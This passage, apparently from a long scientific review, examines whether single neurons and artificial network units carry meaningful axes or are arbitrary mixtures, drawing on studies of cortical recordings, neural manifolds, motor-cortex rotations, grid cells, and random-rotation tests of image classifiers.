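Neurons can have clear tuning even when the angle test finds no categories. Suppose the preferred orientations of V1 neurons are spread evenly over all angles and each neuron's response varies as a cosine around its preferred orientation. The profiles then point evenly in every direction of a plane, so the test finds no categories. Any mixture of these neurons also has cosine tuning around some preferred orientation. The neurons' axes are therefore close to arbitrary in this example, even though each neuron is clearly tuned to orientation. Real V1 neurons often have narrower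 tuning than a cosine, so a mixture of them could respond to several unrelated orientations.

In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) describe recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats doing a task that combined judgements about smells with differences in reward. The neurons did fall into distinct types, and each type's response profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, carried a single variable, the integrated value of the options. This link strengthens the case that features align with individual neurons, because a neuron has its own outgoing fibres, unlike an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

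These studies differ in brain area, task and method, so it is hard to say which difference explains their conflicting results. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by applying one analysis to recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and received water if they turned it the right way. For each of nearly 14,000 neurons, Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly its activity depended on each of eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of the mouse's whiskers.

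They then grouped the neurons in each region by their eight numbers and measured how well separated the groups were. As in the angle test, the null hypothesis was a Gaussian population with the same mean and covariance. They needed this comparison because the grouping method found plausible-looking clusters in the Gaussian data too. Only three regions were significantly more clustered than the matched Gaussian data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch.

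Clustering declined from sensory to cognitive regions, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its position in the hierarchy. Dimensionality rose in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.75. The trends are connected because a population made up of k types of identically responding neurons can have at most k dimensions. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the unclustered regions, clusters appeared, because different regions respond to different things.

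*Nature* published the study in 2026. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports the neuroscientist Stefano Fusi's view that specialised neurons are exceptions rather than the rule. That may be too general, because the eight variables explained only 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity and did not include orientation, the best-known feature that V1 neurons detect. The clusters in V1 were also not all pure, since one combined the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. The study provides good evidence that discrete types are rare for this task, but weaker evidence that neurons have no preferred axes at all.

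Other results suggest that mixing in the prefrontal cortex is not completely random. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random connections only partly explained the mixed selectivity recorded in monkeys. They reproduced the pattern better by rewiring the network with a rule based on Hebb's idea that neurons active together strengthen their connections. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes a newer study that found clusters of prefrontal neurons performing the same computation in different tasks. An experiment with only one task could not detect this reuse.

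### Tuning with two ends, and tuning that reverses

All these tests give each neuron one fixed profile. A common model of inferotemporal neurons does the same with the equation r = c·f, where r is the neuron's response, f is a list of the image's features and c is the neuron's list of weights. The vector c, called the neuron's tuning axis, is a direction in the space of image features, whereas a native axis is a direction in the space of neural activity. If a neuron has one fixed meaning, its tuning axis should be the same for any set of images used to measure it.

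Shi and colleagues found that many face cells have one tuning axis for faces and a different one for other objects. They showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each, and described every image by 60 features taken from AlexNet, an image classifier. They fitted one axis to each cell's responses to objects and another to its responses to faces. The two axes were nearly uncorrelated, and neither explained any of the variation in responses to the other kind of image. In the same analysis, the two axes were correlated for units from AlexNet itself, which have a single axis by design.

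The timing of the responses explained the difference. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis was aligned with its object axis, and both pointed towards face-like images. The face axis then reversed along the two main feature dimensions in 62% of cells in one patch and 57% in the other. The cells also became sensitive to finer details of the face. Shi and colleagues conclude that the population first detects that a face is present and then, after a coordinated switch lasting less than 20 milliseconds, begins to identify whose face it is.

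This switch complicates the match between face cells and the units of the β-VAE. Higgins and colleagues used average firing rates in AM, one of the patches where Shi and colleagues found the switch, so the single meaning they assigned to a neuron may blend two successive ones. Methods that compare only distances could also miss a reversal. If every neuron's response changed sign, the distances between the population's responses to different faces would not change, because multiplying every activity vector by −1 is an orthogonal transformation. But a later area with fixed readout weights would produce the opposite output.

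Neurons in earlier visual areas can be tuned to two features, one that raises their firing and one that lowers it. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a mid-level visual area, while monkeys viewed between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. They used the recordings to train digital twins, networks that predict a neuron's response to any image, and used these to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs. Many neurons fired substantially even when the screen was blank. One feature raised their firing above this baseline, and a different but equally specific feature lowered it. Images between these extremes produced intermediate responses. The same kind of tuning appeared in mice.

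Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses would miss half of this tuning. The arrangement resembles the antipodal pairs in the toy model of superposition, in which a single unit stores two features with opposite signs. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that it may similarly let the brain represent the same number of features with fewer neurons, although the theories based on energy use imply that maintaining a high baseline takes a lot of energy. Whether such a neuron has two meanings, like a polysemantic unit, or one meaning with two ends depends partly on how one describes it.

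### Limits of the stimuli and the samples

Digital twins let researchers test many more images, but the extra responses are predictions. Only 52% of the V4 neurons had twins accurate enough for Karantzas and colleagues to use. The neurons' measured selectivity, based on how unevenly they responded to different images, correlated with the twins' predictions at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. The two-ended tuning may also partly reflect contrast, because the researchers equalised the images' overall energy but could not remove every effect of their spatial structure.

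Studies of neurons involved in decisions are limited by having too few tasks rather than too few images. Two prefrontal neurons with the same profile across 24 conditions might behave differently in a twenty-fifth, and a neuron that shows pure selectivity in one task might show mixed selectivity in another. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might also respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations than in a laboratory task.

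Recording only some of a brain area's neurons creates a separate problem. A rotation of the whole area would mix every neuron with every other, but researchers can only mix the ones they have recorded. They can show that the recorded neurons match some target better than mixtures of those neurons do, as Higgins and colleagues did for 159 cells, but axes that include unrecorded neurons might match even better. Electrodes can also merge the spikes of neighbouring neurons, which makes two pure neurons look like one mixed neuron.

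Recordings alone don't show that other neurons use a cell's signal. Electrically stimulating face patches distorts how faces look to the person or animal without similarly distorting other objects, so these patches contribute to perception. But the current activates many neurons at once, so the distortion can't show whether any single neuron's axis matters.

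## Recordings from neural populations: manifolds and rotational dynamics

Electrode arrays and microscopes can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Many neuroscientists treat the population's activity vector as a single point that moves as the animal acts, instead of asking what each neuron responds to. The point often stays close to a surface, called a neural manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

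### Estimating a manifold

The simplest manifold is flat. Suppose two signals, z₁ and z₂, drive 100 neurons, and neuron i fires at the rate

xᵢ = aᵢz₁ + bᵢz₂ + noise.

Without the noise, every activity vector would lie in the plane spanned by the weight vectors a and b. Principal component analysis (PCA) can find this plane from the recording alone. It subtracts each neuron's average rate and computes the covariance matrix C, which contains the covariance of every pair of neurons. The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the activity varies most. The next eigenvector is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

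If the weights, the signals and each neuron's noise all have a variance of 1, the first two components have a variance of about 101 each and the other 98 have about 1 each. The signals contribute about 100 times as much variance as the noise along each of the first two components, but only twice as much in a single neuron. This difference is the main practical reason for analysing the population.

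Neural manifolds can be curved. If a population represents the direction of an animal's head, its activity may trace a ring, which is one-dimensional because a single angle gives the position on it. PCA needs at least two components to capture the ring, and many more if each neuron responds only to a narrow range of directions. The number of components PCA finds can therefore be much larger than the number of variables the population represents.

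Rotating the axes does not affect these results. The covariance matrix becomes QCQᵀ, each eigenvector v becomes Qv, and the eigenvalues remain the same. Since (Qv)·(Qx) = v·x, a plot of the activity along the components does not change. Factor analysis, a common alternative, by contrast assumes that each neuron has its own independent noise, so its noise covariance Ψ is diagonal. A rotation turns Ψ into QΨQᵀ, which is usually not diagonal. Factor analysis therefore gives the native axes a special role, but only in its model of the noise.

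Finding a manifold doesn't prove that the brain uses it. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the dimensions of a recording is a convenient way to study it, from a strong one, that neural circuits compute using those reduced dimensions. Seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true, so the strong one needs other kinds of evidence.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

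Neurons in the motor cortex were hard to explain one at a time. A neuron may fire most for leftward reaches before the movement starts and most for rightward reaches once it is under way, and researchers disagreed about whether such neurons represent muscle activity, hand velocity or something else. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) proposed a view in which a single neuron's tuning is incidental and the population is a dynamical system, whose current activity largely determines how that activity will change next.

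The data include 469 single neurons recorded one electrode at a time from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and 364 further recordings from electrode arrays in two of the monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached for the target in a straight line or around obstacles. Each of the nine datasets contained 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

Churchland and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing rate over all trials with the same kind of reach, using about 810 trials per neuron. They rescaled the rates so that the most active neurons would not dominate, then subtracted each neuron's average over all reaches at each moment, leaving only the differences between reaches. They kept 200 milliseconds of activity from around the start of the movement-related response, sampled every 10 milliseconds, and used PCA to reduce it to six dimensions.

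The next step was to estimate the rate of change, dx/dt, from the difference between successive samples and to fit the equation

dx/dt = Mx,

where x is now the six-dimensional activity and M is a matrix that is the same for every reach and every moment. An unrestricted M can describe growth, decay, rotation or a combination of these. Churchland and colleagues also fitted a version restricted to skew-symmetric matrices, for which Mᵀ = −M. Such a matrix can only describe rotation, because xᵀMx = 0, so the activity always changes at right angles to its current position and its length stays constant.

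In two dimensions, the only skew-symmetric matrices have the rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0). Starting from (A, 0), the solution is

x(t) = (A cos ωt, A sin ωt),

a circle of radius A that the activity travels around at ω radians per second. The matrix has the imaginary eigenvalues iω and −iω, so one can read the speed directly from them. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has three such pairs, and the two eigenvectors of each pair define a plane of rotation. The method, called jPCA, plots the activity in the plane with the fastest rotation.

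In this plane, the activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even when the hand moved in opposite directions. The state reached during preparation determined the rotation's starting angle and size. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Two or three planes, in which the activity rotated at different speeds, usually captured 50–70%. The skew-symmetric matrix fitted the rates of change nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix.

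For comparison, Churchland and colleagues simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, and others tuned to a mixture of its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population's activity rotated consistently, and neither did the activity recorded from the monkeys' muscles. The muscle activity could nonetheless come from rotations. A model that summed one fast and one slow oscillation reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The model could adjust the size and phase of both oscillations, as well as a baseline, for each reach, which makes the close fit less impressive.

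A more surprising prediction was that faster reaches would involve larger rotations but not faster ones. In two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotation was slightly slower during fast reaches, at 8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* describes similar structure in two people with ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons, while they moved a cursor with a finger.

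### Two meanings of rotation

These rotations happen over time. They are unrelated to a rotation of the axes, which changes how one describes the activity at every moment. Suppose we define new units by y = Qx. Then

dy/dt = Q(dx/dt) = QMx = (QMQᵀ)y,

so QMQᵀ takes the place of M. It is still skew-symmetric, because its transpose is QMᵀQᵀ = −QMQᵀ. If Mv = λv, then (QMQᵀ)(Qv) = λQv, so its eigenvalues are also the same. The planes turn with the axes, and the plotted circles do not change.

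In the two-dimensional example, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives units that follow A cos(ωt + 45°) and A sin(ωt + 45°). The new units oscillate like the old ones, but at a different phase. Churchland and colleagues modeled a population in which each unit mixed the underlying oscillations with random weights, and it also produced clear rotations. The plot would have been the same if each unit had carried only one oscillation and the population's geometry had stayed the same.

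The published analysis rescales each neuron separately, and this step depends on the native axes because rescaling random mixtures of neurons would not be equivalent. The invariance is therefore exact only from the PCA step onwards. Apart from the rescaling, the finding would have been the same whether or not single neurons have a special role. It is evidence that a few population patterns describe reaching well, but it can't show that the neurons' own axes are arbitrary.

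### Sequences, smooth data and feedback

Critics have argued that the rotations have a simpler source. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of the original datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity, they saw a wave of activity pass through the population in roughly the same order for different reaches. They then simulated neurons that resembled motor cortex only in that each fired a brief burst slightly later than the one before.

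At first, jPCA found only noise in these simulations, because subtracting the average over reaches removed most of the sequence. When Lebedev and colleagues delayed the whole sequence in some conditions, jPCA produced circles, but not if all the neurons peaked together. They also used ordinary regression to map the monkey data onto a figure of eight, and the mapping still worked for reaches not used in the fitting. They concluded that the rotations reveal little beyond the fact that neurons respond at different times.

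Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, examined 59 recordings and found that a wave model fitted all of them well. To explain why a wave produces rotations, they used a matrix whose entry for neurons i and j is the sum of (dxᵢ/dt)xⱼ over time, where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i. If the neurons are silent at the beginning and end, the product rule makes this sum equal to minus the sum of xᵢ(dxⱼ/dt), so the matrix is skew-symmetric. The entry is zero when two neurons have identical, simultaneous bursts and becomes non-zero when there is a delay between them.

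The product rule applies to any activity that returns to its starting point, so skew-symmetry in this matrix is not specific to waves. Kuzmina and colleagues also conclude that a wave is sufficient but not necessary for rotations in a single condition. Whether different conditions rotate together depends on how much the activity varies between conditions relative to within each one.

The sequence and the rotation may be two descriptions of the same activity. If the activity rotates in a single plane, every neuron follows a cosine with its own phase, and sorting the neurons by phase always produces a wave. This remains true after any rotation of the axes, because a weighted sum of cosines with the same frequency is another cosine. Rotational activity alone is therefore not evidence that the native axes, those of individual neurons, are special. A sequence in which each neuron fires a single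 brief burst would be evidence, because a random mixture of such neurons would rise and fall many times.

PCA itself can also create apparent oscillations, as Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). The simplest case is a row of N measurements in which each is correlated only with its two neighbours, with strength ρ. Kuzmina and colleagues give the formula for the jth eigenvector of their covariance matrix, whose lth entry is proportional to

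sin(jlπ/(N + 1)).

If the measurements are taken at successive moments and ρ is positive, the first component rises and falls once, and the second completes a full wave. Plotting one against the other gives a curved path, although nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, conclude more generally that PCA optimises particular statistical features of the data, which need not correspond to the most intuitive explanation.

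Churchland and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by shuffling their data, which removed the rotations, but shuffling can also destroy simpler structure that produced them. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a stricter control in *Structure in neural population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?* They generated artificial data with the same averages as the recordings and the same covariances across neurons, times and conditions, so the artificial data were as smooth as the real data. The motor cortex recordings still had stronger rotational structure than the artificial data, so smoothness probably doesn't explain the rotations.

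This control does not rule out sequential firing. The artificial data preserve the correlations between neurons and between moments in time, but not any consistent tendency for one neuron to lead another. Real data with a fixed firing order would therefore also pass the test.

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compares recordings from motor and visual cortex. If the neurons' activity reflects a few external variables, a few basic response patterns should be enough to reconstruct every neuron's activity. If it follows dx/dt = Mx, the activity in each condition depends linearly on its starting state, so a few basic conditions should be enough to reconstruct the rest. Reconstruction from basic response patterns worked better for the visual recordings, while reconstruction from basic conditions worked better for the motor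 recordings. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched this result.

Even if the activity follows a dynamical rule, connections within the motor cortex may not produce it. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes rotations in motor cortex and in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, after a sudden load displaced a monkey's arm. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, artificial networks in that study also produced rotations without internal recurrent connections. Feedback from the moving arm can't explain the start of the rotations in the reaching experiment, since about 150 milliseconds of neural change came before the hand moved, but signals from other brain areas might.

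The rotations also do not occur in every movement or brain area. Kuzmina and colleagues note that researchers found none in the motor cortex during grasping, and that activity in the supplementary motor area rotated when monkeys turned a pedal by hand but not when they reached.

### Learning with a fixed manifold

Experimenters can test directly whether a manifold matters by making an animal's success depend on it. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. A computer used factor analysis to reduce the firing rates x to ten numbers, z = Lx, and converted these into the cursor's velocity, v = Bz. Because the experimenters chose L and B, they knew exactly how each pattern of activity would move the cursor.

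Once a monkey could control the cursor, the experimenters changed the rule in one of two ways. Shuffling the ten numbers before applying B required the monkey to associate activity patterns within the existing manifold with new movements. Shuffling the neurons before applying L required the monkey to produce patterns outside the manifold. Within a session of a few hours, the monkeys learned the first change much more readily than the second.

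Shuffling the neurons is a special case of rotating the axes, since a permutation matrix is orthogonal. The shuffle left the population's geometry unchanged, but the computer's readout now pointed in directions that the monkeys' brains did not easily produce. Rotating the activity therefore makes no difference only if whatever reads the activity rotates with it. This does not make single neurons special, because the manifold's directions can involve all of them. Rotating the neural activity, the manifold and the computer's readout together would not change the experiment's result.

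The limit isn't permanent. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys learned changes of the second kind over several days, and that new activity patterns appeared as they learned.

### Dynamics shared between animals

The recorded neurons of two animals do not match one to one, but the paths of their population activity may still correspond. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, using recordings from monkeys reaching for targets and mice reaching for and pulling a joystick. They reduced each animal's activity to a few dimensions, then used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of one animal's dimensions that correlated as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's.

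After this alignment, the activity of different animals followed similar paths over time. A decoder (a formula that predicts movement from neural activity) could be transferred from one animal to another of the same species. The paths were also similar while monkeys were only planning a movement, and in the striatum of mice. Artificial networks trained to produce the same behaviour could have different dynamics, so similar behaviour alone does not guarantee similar dynamics.

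In Yamins and Nayebi's terms, this is evidence for weak alignment between brains, in which a linear map converts one population's activity into another's. Canonical correlation allows stretching as well as rotation, so the distances between activity patterns don't have to match. It cannot show whether individual neurons have counterparts in other animals, because rotating either population's axes would not change the result.

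### Separate tasks in perpendicular directions

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) studied how a population avoids confusing two tasks that use the same inputs. People judged pictures of trees by leaf density in one task and branch density in the other, and a coloured frame showed which task applied. With training, their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%.

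Small artificial networks learned an equivalent problem in two ways, depending on the size of their initial weights. With large initial weights, the hidden layer kept both properties of each image in both tasks. With small initial weights, it mostly suppressed the irrelevant property and represented the two relevant properties in perpendicular directions. Brain scans of 32 people showed the second arrangement in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, while early visual areas represented the images similarly in both tasks. People with more clearly separated brain activity also made fewer errors caused by the irrelevant property.

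This evidence concerns only geometry. A brain scan measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, and Flesch and colleagues compared the distances between activity patterns, which do not depend on the axes. In recordings of single neurons from two monkeys, one monkey had the perpendicular arrangement, but the other's neurons mostly represented colour, even when the task depended on motion.

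In the artificial networks, however, the geometry came from individual units. Suppose two image properties, p and q, range from −1 to 1, and a context signal c is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two ReLU units can separate the tasks:

h₁ = ReLU(p + c), h₂ = ReLU(q − c).

In the first task, the activity is (p + 1, 0), and in the second it is (0, q + 1). Each task has its own unit, and the two directions are perpendicular because the ReLU switches off the other unit in each task. Rotating the axes before the ReLU would break this mechanism.

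Up to about 60% of the hidden units in the trained networks responded in only one task. Silencing these units reduced accuracy to about 70%, whereas silencing units whose responses did not depend on the task had no effect. In the monkey with the perpendicular arrangement, about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task. This similarity to the networks suggests that the monkey may have relied on those neurons, but nobody silenced them to test this.

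### Grid cells on a torus

In a few cases, researchers understand both the single neurons and the manifold. Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, fires when the animal is at locations that form a triangular lattice. Cells in the same group, called a module, have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another.

If an animal moves one full period of the lattice in either of two directions, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The population activity should therefore have the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, using simultaneous recordings from hundreds of grid cells in rats. They connected nearby activity patterns at gradually increasing distances and looked for features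 that lasted over a wide range of distances. They found one connected surface, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, as in a torus.

Each cell was active mainly at one place on the torus, and that place stayed the same when the rat moved to another environment or slept. This suggests that connections within the network maintain the torus without needing signals from the surroundings.

A simplified formula shows what a rotation of the axes would do. Write the firing rate of cell i at position s as a sum of three waves and a baseline,

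rᵢ(s) = 1.5 + cos k₁·(s − φᵢ) + cos k₂·(s − φᵢ) + cos k₃·(s − φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the cell's shift and the vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal length, point 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. All the cells' rates are combinations of six functions, a sine and a cosine for each wave, plus the baseline. The curved two-dimensional torus therefore fits into six flat dimensions.

If two cells have lattices half a period apart, two of their three waves have opposite signs. Rotating the cells' axes by 45 degrees produces one unit proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. In the sum, the two opposite waves cancel, leaving only parallel stripes. In the difference, the third wave cancels. This unit still peaks at every point of the first cell's lattice, but it has equally deep troughs at the points of the second cell's lattice, and its pattern no longer looks the same when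 turned by 60 degrees. The rotation preserves all distances, so the torus is unchanged, but neither unit has a grid cell's firing pattern.

The population analysis identifies the states the network can occupy, and the native axes show how the network divides those states among its cells. A researcher who measured only the distances between those states would find the torus but could not discover that the firing patterns of single cells form lattices.

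### How many dimensions cortical activity has

The small number of dimensions found in many studies may partly result from the experiments themselves. The average responses to 24 conditions can span at most 24 dimensions, however many neurons one records, and smoothing over time removes further differences. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) used far more conditions, showing mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

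They showed every image twice. They found the principal components of the first set of responses, then measured how much of the activity along each component recurred in the second set, which excludes noise that differs between presentations. The repeatable variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would contain about 34% of the repeatable variance and the first 100 about 61%. Such a spectrum has no point where the signal ends and the remaining components can be safely discarded.

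Stringer and colleagues also proved a limit on how slowly the variance can fall. If the stimuli vary in d ways and small changes in a stimulus cause only small changes in the response, the variance must fall faster than n to the power −(1 + 2/d). This limit is n⁻³ for d = 1 and n⁻¹·²⁵ for d = 8. Natural images vary in so many ways that the limit is close to 1/n. The visual cortex therefore seems to use nearly as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images. The variance fell faster for simpler sets of images, as the theory predicts.

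In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling of dimensionality with neuron number* (2024), Manley, Lu and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. But the number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, and most of the additional dimensions had no obvious connection to behaviour or stimuli.

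These results are compatible with low-dimensional accounts of reaching, since a few dimensions can contain most of the variance while many small ones remain. It is less clear whether the small ones matter. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports that principal components with more variance change more slowly in recordings from the mouse cortex and hippocampus, so keeping only the first few favours slow activity.

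As with the prefrontal recordings, none of these measurements can show whether the native axes are special.

### From manifolds back to circuits

A manifold describes neural activity, but explaining how the brain produces that activity requires describing the connections between neurons. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, argue that one account can include both. The link between manifold and circuit is easiest to see in the fly's navigation system, where the neurons that track the fly's heading form a physical ring. Activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, so the layout of the cells has the same shape as the manifold.

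In networks where single neurons have irregular, mixed responses, they suggest that the circuit consists of interactions between population patterns. The simplest example is a connection matrix W = mnᵀ, which has a rank of one. Its effect on the activity is

Wx = m(n·x),

so the network measures its activity along direction n and responds along direction m. Every neuron may take part, yet the whole matrix performs a single operation. After a rotation, m becomes Qm and n becomes Qn, and the operation is the same.

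Langdon and Engel (2025) turned this idea into a method in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. The method describes the activity of a large population as y = Ez, where z is the activity of a small circuit of a few nodes and E assigns each node a direction in the space of neurons. The nodes have their own connections and apply a non-linearity. In artificial networks trained on a task like the monkeys' colour and motion task, the small circuit's nodes for the current context inhibited the irrelevant sensory signal. Changing the large network's connections along the corresponding directions affected its choices as the small circuit predicted. Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex also showed suppression of the irrelevant signal.

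The nodes of this small circuit have privileged axes because the non-linearity acts on each node separately. Those axes need not line up with single neurons, since E can spread each node over the whole population. If this account is right, some features have definite axes that researchers could not find by recording neurons one at a time or by measuring only the distances between activity patterns.

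## Tests that compare native axes with randomly rotated ones

A random rotation keeps every distance and angle in a population's activity and changes only the axes. If single units match a comparison target better than rotated units do, the geometry can't explain the difference, because both sets of units share it. The random-rotation control is therefore the most direct test of whether the native axes are privileged. It requires only recorded activity and a target to compare the units with.

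### Random directions in image classifiers

The first well-known test found no difference between native and random axes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned interpreting a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. For unit i, these are the images x with the largest values of φ(x)·eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activity vector and eᵢ is the unit's axis. They replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in the image classifier AlexNet, and found that the images selected either way looked coherent. For example, the digits that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those with the largest values along a random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer.

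Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, came to the opposite conclusion by scoring units automatically. They used images in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method marks the parts of the images where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the parts labelled as showing a concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score for that concept exceeds 0.04.

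Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other trained versions of AlexNet and found a clear drop in both.

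The two tests disagreed mainly because a direction can easily pass a test that checks only the few images with the highest activation along it. Images of the same digit produce similar activity, so they form a cluster. The top images along any direction, random or not, mostly come from one cluster and therefore look alike. This depends only on the geometry, which a rotation preserves. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

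The overlap score covers far more of each unit's responses. Suppose heads fill 1% of the total image area and a unit marks 0.5%, with 80% of the marked area on heads. The overlap is then 0.4% of the image area and the combined area is 1.1%, so the score is 0.36. A rotated direction might have heads in all ten of the images that activate it most but only 10% of its marked area on heads. Its score would be 0.03, too low to count as a detector. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes a less extreme real case, in which the images that most activated a rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

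The score is limited too, because a unit that detects something missing from the list of concepts doesn't count toward it. The 80% drop therefore shows that AlexNet's units match human visual categories better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that they match every feature better.

The rotation hardly affected the network's performance. In a further experiment, the researchers froze AlexNet's lower layers, rotated their output and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Brown and colleagues' rotated classifiers did much worse, but they applied the rotation just before a non-linearity. In the AlexNet experiment, the next operation was a matrix multiplication, and retraining its weights can undo a rotation.

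### Rotating by a fraction

Bau and colleagues also turned the axes gradually. Any rotation consists of turns within separate, mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The fractional rotation Q^α turns every plane by α times its full angle, so α = 0 leaves the native axes alone and α = 1 gives the full random rotation. A formula for it is

Q^α = exp(α log Q),

with the exponential and logarithm of a matrix. If Q is the 45-degree turn of redness and roundness, Q^½ turns the axes by 22.5 degrees. With independent features of equal variance, the first unit's correlation with redness falls from 1 to 0.92 at α = ½ and 0.71 at α = 1.

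If the native axes are arbitrary, the match should stay the same as α changes. In AlexNet, the number of detectors fell as α rose. But such a decline does not show that the native axes are the best ones, as the layer of fifty mixed pairs in the first section illustrates.

### Matching units without naming them

Researchers can avoid the list of concepts by testing whether the units of one network have counterparts in another. They can give both networks the same stimuli and pair units whose responses correlate. This is straightforward when the networks are the same size. When the sizes differ, a simple solution is to match each unit with its best partner in the other network and let several units share a partner, but this favors large networks. Suppose that network X has two units, network Y has two units unrelated to those in X, and network Z contains copies of all four. X and Y both match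 Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solve this by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each of the Nₓ units in X holds 1/Nₓ of a total supply, and each of the N_y units in Y needs 1/N_y of it. Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from unit i to unit j. With profiles xᵢ and yⱼ scaled so that xᵢ·yⱼ is their correlation, the similarity score is

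s = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ.

In the example, each unit of X holds ½ and each unit of Z needs ¼. A unit of X can send only half of its supply to its own copy, and the rest must go to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1. The associated distance,

d = √(min_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. For networks of equal size, the best plan is an ordinary one-to-one pairing. Reordering the units changes neither measure, but rotating the axes generally does.

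Khosla and Williams used the score to compare convolutional networks that classified small photographs. They rotated one network's activity by Q^α and left the other's alone. The match was best in the native basis and declined as α rose, in both early and late layers. This held for pairs of networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture or training photographs.

This appears compatible with the finding by Brown and colleagues that image classifiers with different starting weights did not develop the same axes, because the two studies used different standards. Brown and colleagues compared the match between networks with a perfect score and with the match between untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams compared it with the match after a random rotation. Two networks' axes can agree more than chance would produce and still be far from identical, which is how Khosla and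 Williams describe the axes of their networks.

### Vision and hearing

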